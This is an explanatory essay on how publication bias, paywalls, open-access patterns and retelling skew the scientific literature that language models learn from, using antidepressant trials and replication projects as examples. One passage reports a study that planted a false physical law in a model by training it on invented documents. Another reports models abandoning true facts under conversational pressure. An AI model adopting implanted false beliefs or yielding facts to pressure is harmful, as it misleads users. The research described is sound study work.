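# How the scientific literature that AI models can access shapes what they believe

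## How a published claim becomes part of a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them whether a drug works or a chemical is dangerous. The answer depends heavily on the text the model learned from, which covers only part of scientific research and is not a random sample of it. Scientists leave some studies unpublished, and publishers charge for access to many others. AI developers collect part of what remains and give some sources more weight than others. Journalists, encyclopedia editors and forum users then repeat some findings many times and never mention others. Any of these steps might favour particular scientific claims, or might only leave models with less information. Telling these outcomes apart takes some background on how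 models learn and a little arithmetic.

### Learning, recall and search

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the basic mechanism. A model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". In the first phase of training, pre-training, the model gets the opening of a passage and predicts the next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats across the training corpus, the collection of text from which a model first learns. It rewards predicting a passage correctly, whether or not the passage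 is true. A later phase, fine-tuning, uses human ratings and similar signals to make the replies more conversational and useful.

Developers describe their training data only in general terms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from the public internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is a little more specific. It names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and mentions other datasets that include scientific and technical content.

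A model can answer a question by recall, using only what training left in its parameters, or by search, using documents that a tool fetches. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two abilities separately. On the recall test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5 55.8% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On the search test, the same models scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the differences do not measure what search adds. Every answer in the recall test appears in Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in the training corpus of every large model. The researchers deliberately picked hard questions, but the errors still show that a model can fail to recall a fact that is in its training corpus.

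### What "model belief" means

Model belief means the answer a model gives consistently when a question is worded in different ways, together with the probability it puts on that answer. The term does not imply inner experience. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel proposes a similar notion, written "belief\*". A language model has a belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently outputs this when asked, uses it where it is relevant to other answers, rarely outputs the opposite, and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. Schwitzgebel thinks models come close to this for common knowledge but often fall short on more obscure matters.

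Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model has no use for the winnings, and researchers can inspect its internal computations instead. They propose that an internal state counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. This notion of belief is more demanding than the behavioural one, which is usually enough for tracing the influence of a literature because the answer is what reaches a reader.

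An older model's answer to a single phrasing of a question is weak evidence of what it believes, because rewording the question can change the answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer across all rewordings for roughly 70 to 85% of test questions. Newer models are more consistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording turned 21.5% of GPT-3.5's correct answers wrong, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4.1 and 2.2% for a small Qwen model that reasons before answering.

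The probability can come from the model's token predictions. If a question has options A and B, and the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, researchers divide each by the sum of the two to get 75% for A. They can also ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods matched the model's actual rate of correct answers about equally well, though the token probabilities tended to be higher. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which method looks better can depend on how the comparison is set up. Researchers therefore can't treat a 75% from one method as the same measurement as a 75% from the other.

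BrainBench tests models on research findings without asking them questions. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes how neuroscientists took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote an altered version of each, for instance changing "decreases" to "increases". The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to the model, token by token.

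*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) explains a flaw in tests that compare the right answer with a single wrong one. Suppose half the documents on a question give the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong ones. A model that merely reproduces those frequencies puts 50% on the right answer and 5% on each wrong one. The right answer is then ten times as probable as the wrong one in every comparison, even though the model has no leaning towards the truth. Krestnikov's remedy is to divide the probability of the right answer by the total for all the answers, which gives 50% in this case.

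Even a carefully measured belief may hold in one setting and fail in another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used conversational pressure to get models to give up, or suspend judgment on, even facts such as the Earth being round, although some newer models held out longer. Because the pressure came from the conversation and contained no specific evidence, the reversals reveal little about the training corpus. Asking a neutral question at the start of a conversation is a better way to study the corpus's influence.

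### The steps from study to answer

Take any scientific claim, say that a certain supplement lowers blood pressure, and all the studies that have tested it. Some support the claim. The others include null results, studies that do not find the effect they looked for, and studies that find the opposite. Between such a study and a model's answer there are seven steps:

1. Researchers run the study and obtain a result.
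2. They publish it in a journal or as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review. Publication bias is the greater chance of publication that positive results have over null ones.
3. The paper is either open access, which means free to read online, with or without a reuse licence, or paywalled, which means that only subscribers and people who pay can read it in full.
4. A developer collects the text. Anthropic (2026), in a summary of the training content for its Claude Opus 5, wrote that its web crawler respects paywalls and password protection. Agreements with publishers can bring in text that a crawler cannot reach.
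5. The developer filters the collection, removes duplicates and sets the data mix, the share of training tokens that each source gets.
6. Other people retell the finding in reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, many of which also end up in the corpus.
7. Training turns the corpus into parameters, from which the model later answers.

The order is simplified. For example, a news story can add a paywalled paper's finding to the corpus, and a search tool can give the model a document long after training has ended.

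The idea of such a chain is older than language models. Scargle (1999), in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, listed 14 steps between carrying out a study and including its data in a combined statistical analysis, among them writing the paper, persuading the referee and turning up in a literature search. Scargle argued that people make decisions at every step, so the study's result can influence each one. Studies now go through many of the same decisions before they enter a training corpus.

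### The selection ratio

The selection ratio of a step is how many times likelier a study that supports the claim is to pass that step than a study that does not, counting only studies that reached the step. If 80% of supporting studies are published and 40% of the others are, publication has a ratio of 2. A study can be retold in several documents or in none, so the ratio for retelling is the average number of documents per supporting study divided by the average number per study that does not support the claim. The ratio for weighting also compares average numbers of copies when a developer repeats some documents during training.

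The ratios combine by multiplication. The number of supporting documents in the corpus is the number of supporting studies, times the fraction that passes each step, times the average number of copies. The number of documents on the other side follows in the same way from its own fractions and copies. Dividing the first number by the second gives

odds in the corpus = odds among all studies done × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

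where each r is the selection ratio of one step, and odds are the number that support the claim divided by the number that do not.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, used the single-step version of this in a model of how scientific communities come to accept claims. They gave positive and negative results separate chances of publication and noted that only the ratio of the two matters. In one of their examples, a claim is false, 20% of tests support it by mistake, and negative results are a tenth as likely to be published as positive ones. The odds that a study supports the claim are then 1 to 4 among all studies done and 2.5 to 1 among published studies, so about 71% of the published tests support a false claim. The first term of the formula, the odds among all studies done, is a record of what researchers found. It is a better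 guide than the published record, but it is still not the probability that the claim is true.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) also multiplies biases across the stages of an automated research system. Chauhan assumes rough factors of 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing about them and 1.2 for automated review, which combine to about 2.18. Chauhan applies this combined factor to a difference between two probabilities, which for psychology raises an estimated gap of 0.56 to 1.22. Such a gap cannot exceed 1, so Chauhan treats the product only as an index. Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit and always convert back into a percentage.

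In this made-up example of the formula, researchers have run 100 studies of a claim, and 50 support it. The table leaves out collection and weighting because they affect both groups of studies equally.

| Step | Supporting the claim | Not supporting it | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies run | 50 | 50 | – |
| Published (80% against 40%) | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Free to read (50% of each) | 20 | 10 | 1 |
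| Retold (6 documents per study against 2) | 120 | 20 | 3 |

The odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 1 × 2 × 1 × 3, or 6 to 1. Evenly divided research has become a corpus in which 86% of the documents support the claim. Neither of the two steps that favor the claim is extreme. The publication ratio, for example, is close to what de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) found for antidepressant trials in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*.

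### Ignorance and bias

The paywall in this example removed half of the published papers but did not change the odds. If it had removed nine in ten, 4 supporting papers and 2 others would have remained, and retelling would have turned them into 24 supporting documents and 4 others, still a ratio of 6 to 1. The model would have a fifth as much material to learn from and might recall nothing about the claim, but the corpus would not favor the claim any more strongly. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, state the general principle for journals: multiplying every study's chance of publication by the same constant does not change the distribution of published results.

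If the paywall instead leaves 60% of the supporting papers and 40% of the others accessible, the corpus grows from 140 documents to 160, but it also becomes more lopsided, with the odds rising to 9 to 1. A step that keeps equal shares of both groups, a ratio of 1, reduces the information available to a model without biasing it. Missing studies create bias only if their conclusions differ from those of the studies that remain, which can't be determined by counting the missing papers.

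Each ratio applies to one claim, so the same paywall could be neutral on one question and slanted on another. The ratio also describes averages, and small literatures can depart from averages by chance. If each of the 20 unsupportive papers in the example has an independent one-in-ten chance of being free to read, there is about a 12% chance that none will be, which would leave the corpus with no free paper against the claim even though the paywall favours neither side.

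A corpus with odds of 6 to 1 does not necessarily produce a model that gives the claim a probability of 86%, because training does not simply copy frequencies. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so the odds in the corpus were always 1 to 1. When the errors were random, the largest model in that comparison put 59% of the probability on the correct solution. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was about 49%.

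## Which results get published

A study's result can affect whether a model learns about it, first by affecting whether the study is published. Measuring this effect requires a list of every study done, including unpublished ones. Such lists are rare, but drug regulators and some research programmes keep them.

### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report the results of its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for publications matching 74 trials in the FDA's files, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those,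 22 never appeared, 3 appeared as negative, and 11 appeared in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome.

The 22 missing trials are a case of publication bias. The 11 others illustrate selective outcome reporting, in which researchers publish a study but choose which of its results to present. Researchers usually measure several outcomes in a trial and name one in advance as the primary outcome. If the drug fails on that one, they can open the results section with another on which it did better.

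The selection ratio for publication here is 97% (37 of 38) divided by 39% (14 of 36), or about 2.5, but this understates how lopsided the published record was. In the FDA's files, the odds of a positive result were almost even, at 38 to 36. The missing trials raised them to 37 to 14, or 2.6 to 1. Another 11 trials were published as positive although the FDA had not judged them so, which raised the odds to 48 to 3, or 16 to 1. Selective reporting therefore multiplied the odds by about 6, a larger distortion than the missing trials caused. The selection ratio needs a correction when papers change tr—results in this way, because a developer who collected every published antidepressant paper would still have 11 with the wrong conclusion.

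Selection also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The older antidepressants beat placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and by 0.41 in the journals, about a third more.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the other 15, they reported 7 as negative and did not publish 6. The last two appeared only in a combined paper, which reached a positive result using a different method of handling patients who dropped out. It did not give the disappointing results of the separate trials until the fifth page of its results section. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%,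 and the inflation of the effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

The improvement was uneven. All five unfavourable trials of one drug, vilazodone, stayed unpublished, while both drugs approved in 2013 had an accurate report for every trial. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials and reporting their results probably helped, though they note that lawsuits and bad publicity may have had the same effect. The new rules did not change the papers that had already been published.

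### Where null results disappear

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used a similarly complete list of studies, 221 survey experiments run from 2002 to 2012 through a US programme called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences. The programme runs experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review and requires samples large enough to detect the effects in question, so poor design is unlikely to explain why null results go missing. The paper classed results as strong, mixed or null, based on how the investigators who ran each experiment described them. Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones.

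| Studies | Positive results published | Other results published | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science experiments, strong against null | 56 of 91 | 10 of 48 | 3.0 |
| Older antidepressant trials | 37 of 38 | 14 of 36 | 2.5 |
| Newer antidepressant trials | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1.7 |

The ratio of 3.0 leaves out the 82 mixed results, 40 of which were published in a journal. Grouping them with the null results would lower the ratio to 1.6. How strong publication bias looks therefore depends partly on which studies are counted as not supporting a claim.

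In the same data, investigators wrote up 96% of the strong results but only 35% of the null ones, a ratio of 2.7. Of the results that were written up, 64% of the strong ones and 59% of the null ones were published, a ratio of 1.1. Multiplying the two ratios gives the overall ratio of 3.0. Most of the missing papers were therefore never written, so no crawler or agreement with a publisher could supply them, although the underlying data may survive in an archive. Journal editors may still bear some responsibility, since researchers may abandon null results because they expect a rejection.

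Franco and colleagues also compared published articles with the original questionnaires, which had an average of 8.7 outcome variables. The articles reported an average of 5.5. Such omissions can mislead even if researchers choose at random what to leave out. Suppose a treatment does nothing and a study measures nine unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A reader who sees only a false positive and does not know that the study measured eight other outcomes will take it much too seriously.

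### How positive the literature is in different fields

Most fields have no complete list of studies, so researchers look for studies whose publication did not depend on the results. Registered Reports come close, because the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

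In odds, that is 24 to 1 compared with about 0.8 to 1, a thirtyfold difference. That figure also reflects selective outcome reporting, and researchers might choose the new format for ideas they already doubt, so 30 is not the selection ratio of publication. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible part of the explanation.

Psychology may also be an extreme case. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of sports science, found supportive results in 669 (55.5%) of the 1,206 articles that stated a hypothesis. Machine learning has its own version of the problem. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid flow equations. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on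 comparisons with weak competitors. If models do absorb a bias from the literature, its size should differ between subjects.

### Why published effects are too large

Even when a claim is true and every published paper is accurate, selection can make the effect look too large. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams each compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. Because people differ, the estimates scatter around 0.2, with a standard error (their typical distance from the truth) of about √(2/50) = 0.2. Suppose also that journals publish only results that are statistically significant and in the expected direction. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

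To qualify, an estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.39. This is 0.96 standard errors above the true value, and about 17% of estimates are that high. The average of those estimates is

0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / 0.17 ≈ 0.5

where φ(0.96), about 0.25, is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The published effect is two and a half times the real one, although nobody has misreported anything. The small studies are to blame. With 400 people per group, about 81% of the studies would qualify, and their average would be 0.22.

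If a treatment does nothing, only 2.5% of studies with 50 people per group would be significant in the expected direction, but their average effect would be 0.47, almost the same as for the treatment that works. The published average is therefore nearly useless for telling the two treatments apart. They differ in the share of studies that go unpublished, 83% for the treatment that works and 97.5% for the one that does nothing, but that share doesn't appear in the published papers a model learns from.

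Large replication projects find inflation of about this size. In SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers repeated published studies from the social and behavioural sciences with new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 49% of 164 papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.52 and 0.20 standard deviations, very close to the numbers in the example. The match is partly luck, because the real studies varied in size and design, and replications can find smaller effects for reasons other than selective publication.

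The 51% that did not replicate are not all false. A replication of the imaginary treatment above, again with 50 people per group, would have only about a 17% chance of success, even though the treatment works. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed 274 effects from SCORE and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Combining each pair, with a correction for bias in the original, gave estimates much closer to the replication than to the original, but 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method, still gave evidence of some effect. These results suggest that effects in this literature are often much smaller than published, and that an unknown but smaller share do not exist.

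People in the SCORE project could tell to some extent, from the papers themselves, which findings to distrust. The best measures of their forecasts were right 76% to 78% of the time about whether a finding would replicate. The project also tested three automated systems, and none was consistently good at predicting replication, though their results may not reflect what current language models could do.

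### Looking for the tilt in models

There is much less evidence on whether any of this changes what models believe. In an early experiment, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, 2019) studied reactions that chemists use to grow crystals. Chemists kept using familiar ingredients and conditions, so the researchers ran 548 reactions with randomly generated settings. An ingredient's popularity was unrelated to its success. Models trained on the smaller, randomised set of reactions made better predictions than models trained on the larger set that chemists had chosen.

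That experiment shows that a skewed record can make a model worse and that more data does not necessarily help. But the models were specialised prediction programs, not language models, and the skew came mainly from which experiments chemists chose to do, so the experiment did not test the effect of publication. Lee describes a later, more relevant study, in which Toniato and colleagues (2025) improved a language model's predictions of reaction outcomes by adding failed reactions to its training.

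Psychology offers a more direct test, because a language model can act as a participant. Cui, Li and Zhou gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the materials from dozens of published experiments and analysed its answers as if people had given them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports that in this study GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Its effects were often larger than those in humans, and it produced significant results in experiments where the original researchers had found none.

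A model that had learned from a literature with inflated effects and few null results might well behave like this, but a more mundane explanation is that simulated participants are too much alike. An effect in standard deviations is a difference divided by the spread of the answers. Suppose a treatment moves the average answer on a rating scale by 0.2 points. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 0.2, and a study with 50 people per group would usually miss it. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same shift gives an effect of 2, and the study would almost certainly detect it. A lack of variety would therefore account for both the larger effects and the extra significant results, even without publication bias.

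Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this explanation on 14 studies that an earlier project, Many Labs 2, had repeated with people. They collected 1,000 responses from each of four models, in most cases at four settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects exceeded 4 standard deviations, and the largest reached 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies was above 2. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied and, in most studies, made the effects smaller.

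Their results also give weak evidence that the models were not simply repeating published findings. People had failed to replicate 5 of the 14 findings. A model that repeated the literature should have reproduced those 5 as readily as the sound ones, but the models seldom reproduced them. At a temperature of 1, for instance, Mistral 7B reproduced 5 of the 7 sound findings it could be tested on and 1 of the 4 unsound ones. The evidence is weak because the samples are tiny and, in some settings, the models also missed most of the sound findings. The literature the models learned from may also have included the failed replications.

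Not all models exaggerate effects, either. Hoq and Weninger used language models to simulate an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of news headlines, some of which carried a credibility label from an AI system. In the human data, the labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in ratings left unexplained by the other factors in the analysis. The figure was 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Both models had presumably learned from much the same published psychology, so publication bias is a poor explanation for such a large gap. They could still share a smaller bias that these differences obscure.

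Models that analyse data also tend to agree with the published paper. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data from published studies. Among 82 studies that human analysts had also redone, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. However, the model had the original paper and instructions to test its claim, while the humans were free to choose a different approach, so the model's agreement is weak evidence about what it had learned in training.

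Lee treats the idea that models inherit a positive bias as a hypothesis and proposes a cleaner test. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show a model only what was known at the start of each, and ask it for the probability of success. Lee expects models to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives good odds to some trials that fail, so it would be more informative to compare the average prediction with the share of all the trials that succeeded. The trials would also need to have ended after the model's training cutoff, or the model might recall the results.

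### The null result gap

Without such tests, Chauhan tries to estimate the problem from the literature. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are "true or successfully replicating". For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36% from a positive share of 92%, which gives 0.56. The 36% comes from a replication project covering 100 studies, while the 92% is an assumption about the literature as a whole, so the two figures do not describe the same set of papers. For drug discovery, Chauhan puts the gap at about 0.60, partly because one team could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies, but gives no figure for the positive share.

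Chauhan offers these as order-of-magnitude estimates, but even as rough estimates they depend heavily on which figures are used. Replacing the 36% with SCORE's 49% lowers the gap for psychology to 0.43. Using the range of 59% to 81% from López-Nicolás's reanalysis lowers it to between 0.33 and 0.11. These replacement figures come from still other sets of papers and are no more correct than the original.

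The gap can also vary widely depending on whether a researcher counts true hypotheses or successful replications, since the definition allows both. In the example with 50 people per group, every published paper is positive and the treatment really works. Counting true hypotheses gives a gap of 1 − 1 = 0, even though 83% of the studies are missing and the published effect is two and a half times too large. Counting successful replications with the same sample size gives a gap of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, which makes a real effect look mostly illusory.

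The amplification index, which multiplies assumed biases in retrieving, writing about and reviewing papers, is less well supported. Chauhan bases the retrieval factor of 1.4 partly on the finding by Franco and colleagues that strong results are more likely to be published. But that selection happens before any system retrieves a paper and already contributes to the null result gap, so multiplying the gap by this factor risks counting the same bias twice. The reviewing factor is based on studies in which AI judges preferred longer answers or the answer they read first, and neither is a preference for positive findings.

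Chauhan points out that even factors of 1.1 at every stage would amplify the bias by a third. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index cannot show a reduction in bias. A system that deliberately searched for failed replications could have a retrieval factor below 1 and reduce the bias it started with. Chauhan acknowledges that nobody has measured these factors in a working system, so their size and direction are both still assumptions.

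## Which articles are free to read, and what a paywall leaves visible

About half of the research papers published in 2025 are free to read, according to the *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers. The dashboard covers 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers. Missing the other half can bias a model only if those papers reach different conclusions from the free ones, and there is very little evidence on whether they do. But a paywall usually doesn't hide the abstract, the short summary at the top of a paper, and abstracts often make results sound more favourable than they are.

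### Routes to open access

Publishers and librarians name the main routes after colours.

| Route | What is free | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The final version, from the journal, as soon as it appears | 44% |
| Green | A copy in an online repository, often the author's accepted manuscript | 3% |
| Bronze | The article on the publisher's website, without a clear open licence | 3% |
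| Subscription only | Usually the abstract | 50% |

STM's gold category includes articles in fully open journals and articles that authors have paid to make free in "hybrid" journals, which otherwise charge for subscriptions. It also includes papers in "diamond" journals, which charge neither readers nor authors. NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, counts articles that a journal opens after an embargo as bronze. The green share looks small partly because STM counts a repository copy as green only if the article isn't also gold.

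Gold open access grew from 14% of papers in 2014 to 40% in 2024, according to STM's *Total View*. Older papers are less often free. *Funders open access mandates* (2026) breaks down about 28 million papers from 2009 to 2024 in Web of Science, a subscription index, and the open categories add up to 35%. A training corpus draws on old papers as well as new ones, so 35% may be a better guide than 50% to how much of the literature a crawler can reach legally.

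The open share also depends on the index and the date of the count. In *Open Access Trends in Scholarly Publishing 2015–2024*, Herb (2025) used OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found that 59% of articles from 2023 were open but only 47% from 2024. An earlier edition of STM's *Total View* puts the 2023 figure at 48%, and the later edition gives 46% for 2024, a difference of only two percentage points. Some of the drop in OpenAlex is probably temporary, because repository copies tend to arrive late. Herb thinks policy changes at some controversial open-access publishers may also have contributed.

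### Who publishes openly

Gold publication usually requires a fee. Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*, estimate that the fees totalled $3.7 billion in 2025, about four times the 2019 figure after adjusting for inflation. They combined list prices with article counts because nobody outside the publishers knows what authors actually pay. A single article can cost several thousand dollars. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, summarise the usual objection that fees move the cost of access from readers to authors and can shut out researchers in poorer countries.

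The figures by country only partly fit that objection. In STM's *Open Access Uptake by Countries/Regions*, the gold share for 2024 was 80% in Sweden, 68% in the United Kingdom, 29% in China and 22% in India. But in the lower-income countries that qualify for Research4Life, a programme that gives their institutions access to journals, it was 45%, above the worldwide share of 40%. Publishers often waive fees for authors in the poorest countries, which may partly explain the higher share. Neylon (2026) points out in *The biggest structural threat to Open Access is (still) researchers* that the most open countries are those that spent heavily on publishing agreements, under which institutions pay instead of individual authors.

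As a result, open papers come from a different mix of regions than papers overall. Authors in the European Union wrote 16% of the world's papers in 2024 but 25% of gold papers, while authors in China wrote 28% of all papers and 20% of gold papers. A paper from the EU was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to be gold as a paper from China.

Broad fields differ much less. According to STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*, the 2025 gold share was 45% in the social sciences and humanities and 44% in science, technology and medicine. Such wide categories can hide a lot of variation, but a market analysis by the publisher Elsevier, *open access insights on disciplinary and global growth*, also found fairly similar shares in 2023 for medicine (43%), environmental and earth sciences (41%) and life sciences (39%). Fields differ more in their route to open access.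 *Sampling nodes and hyperedges via random walks on large hypergraphs* (2025) analysed OpenAlex and found more diamond publishing in the social sciences and more repository copies in the life and physical sciences.

The open-access share also varies by publisher. PLOS and MDPI publish only open journals. Springer Nature's *2025 Open Access Report* puts the share at 53% for its primary research. *Estimating transformative agreement impact on hybrid open access* (2025) puts it at a little over 30% for Wiley's hybrid journals in 2023, even though Wiley was growing fastest of the publishers compared.

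### Do open and paywalled papers reach different conclusions?

To test this directly, researchers could take the studies in many meta-analyses, which pool the results of studies on the same question, and note which are free to read. Comparing the average effects of the free and paywalled studies, or the shares that support the claim, would give the paywall's selection ratio. No large study of this kind seems to exist, so the most important number for this step is missing.

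*Effects of Open Access* (2024), a literature review, found no difference in quality between open and closed publications in the studies it covered. One such study, *Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials*, examined 406 trials from the Gulf states. For 2006 to 2018, 56% of the open-access trials and 57% of the others had a low risk of bias in how they randomly assigned patients to treatments. In earlier years the figures were 15% and 30%, but there were only 13 open-access trials, and the difference was not statistically significant.

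This is mildly reassuring, since badly run trials tend to exaggerate effects, so a quality gap would have been one reason to expect different conclusions from free and paywalled trials. But two groups of equally careful studies can still differ in how often they find an effect, particularly if authors decide which papers to make free after seeing the results.

Some comparisons also don't separate access from prestige. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and Marušić (2019), in *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials*, compared 149 trials from four famous subscription journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Lancet*, with 119 from open publishers. Much of any difference could come from the resources and standards of those four journals. Retraction rates are also hard to interpret because more people can read an open paper and spot its errors, so a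 higher rate among open papers could mean worse papers or closer scrutiny.

There is even less evidence on industry funding. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* followed trials authorised in Hungary and found that 71% of the resulting publications were open, and that none of the factors it examined made open publication more likely. But companies had initiated 320 of the 329 trials whose origin was known, and with only nine others for comparison, the study could hardly have detected a difference between industry and academic research.

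Researchers can occasionally see what they miss by excluding paywalled papers. *Prevalence of Anxiety Among Medical, Dental, and Nursing Students*, a meta-analysis of studies from the Balkans, at first included only open-access papers. The researchers dropped this rule after peer review, which added one study, for a total of nine. They concluded that the rule would have missed relevant evidence, but they could not tell the direction of any remaining bias.

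The selection ratio could plausibly be above or below 1. Authors with a limited budget may pay to make their most striking results free to read, which would push the ratio above 1. But some large open journals, such as *PLOS ONE*, accept papers for sound methods regardless of how interesting the result is, which could make null results easier to publish openly and push the ratio below 1.

Geography can create a tilt even if nobody pays any attention to results. Suppose that researchers in the United Kingdom and China have each published 100 papers on a claim, and that 40 of the British papers and 80 of the Chinese ones support it. These numbers are invented, but the open shares, 68% and 29%, are the real gold shares for 2024. Among all the papers the odds are 120 to 80, or 1.5 to 1. Among the open ones they are

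(0.68 × 40 + 0.29 × 80) to (0.68 × 60 + 0.29 × 20) = 50.4 to 46.6

or about 1.1 to 1. The paywall has a selection ratio of 0.72 against the claim, although within each country it removes the same fraction of both groups. If the British papers were the more favourable ones, the tilt would go the other way. The same arithmetic applies to anything that is related both to a study's conclusion and to its chance of being open, such as its funder or its date. Even an average ratio close to 1 would therefore not rule out large tilts on particular questions.

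### The citation advantage

The dispute over the open-access citation advantage, the finding that open papers generally receive more citations than paywalled ones, gives some indirect evidence on which papers authors choose to open. Lawrence first reported the advantage in 2001, in a study of more than 100,000 computer science conference papers. The average advantage at the 20 leading venues was 286%, according to the summary in *Studies on access* (2009). Later estimates were usually smaller, and researchers found no advantage in some disciplines.

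Open access could cause the extra citations by bringing in readers who would otherwise be shut out. But authors may be more inclined to open their better papers, which would have been cited more anyway. Posting a paper early in a repository can also contribute, because it gives the paper longer to collect citations.

A disputed study of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Eysenbach compared 212 articles whose authors had chosen open access with 1,280 others in the same journal and found that the open ones had a clear citation advantage. *Citation advantage of Open Access articles likely explained by quality differential*, a reply to that study, noted that the open articles were more than twice as likely to appear on the journal's cover and nearly twice as likely to get media coverage. The journal also made all its articles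 free after six months. On the reply's reading, authors had paid to open papers that would have attracted attention anyway.

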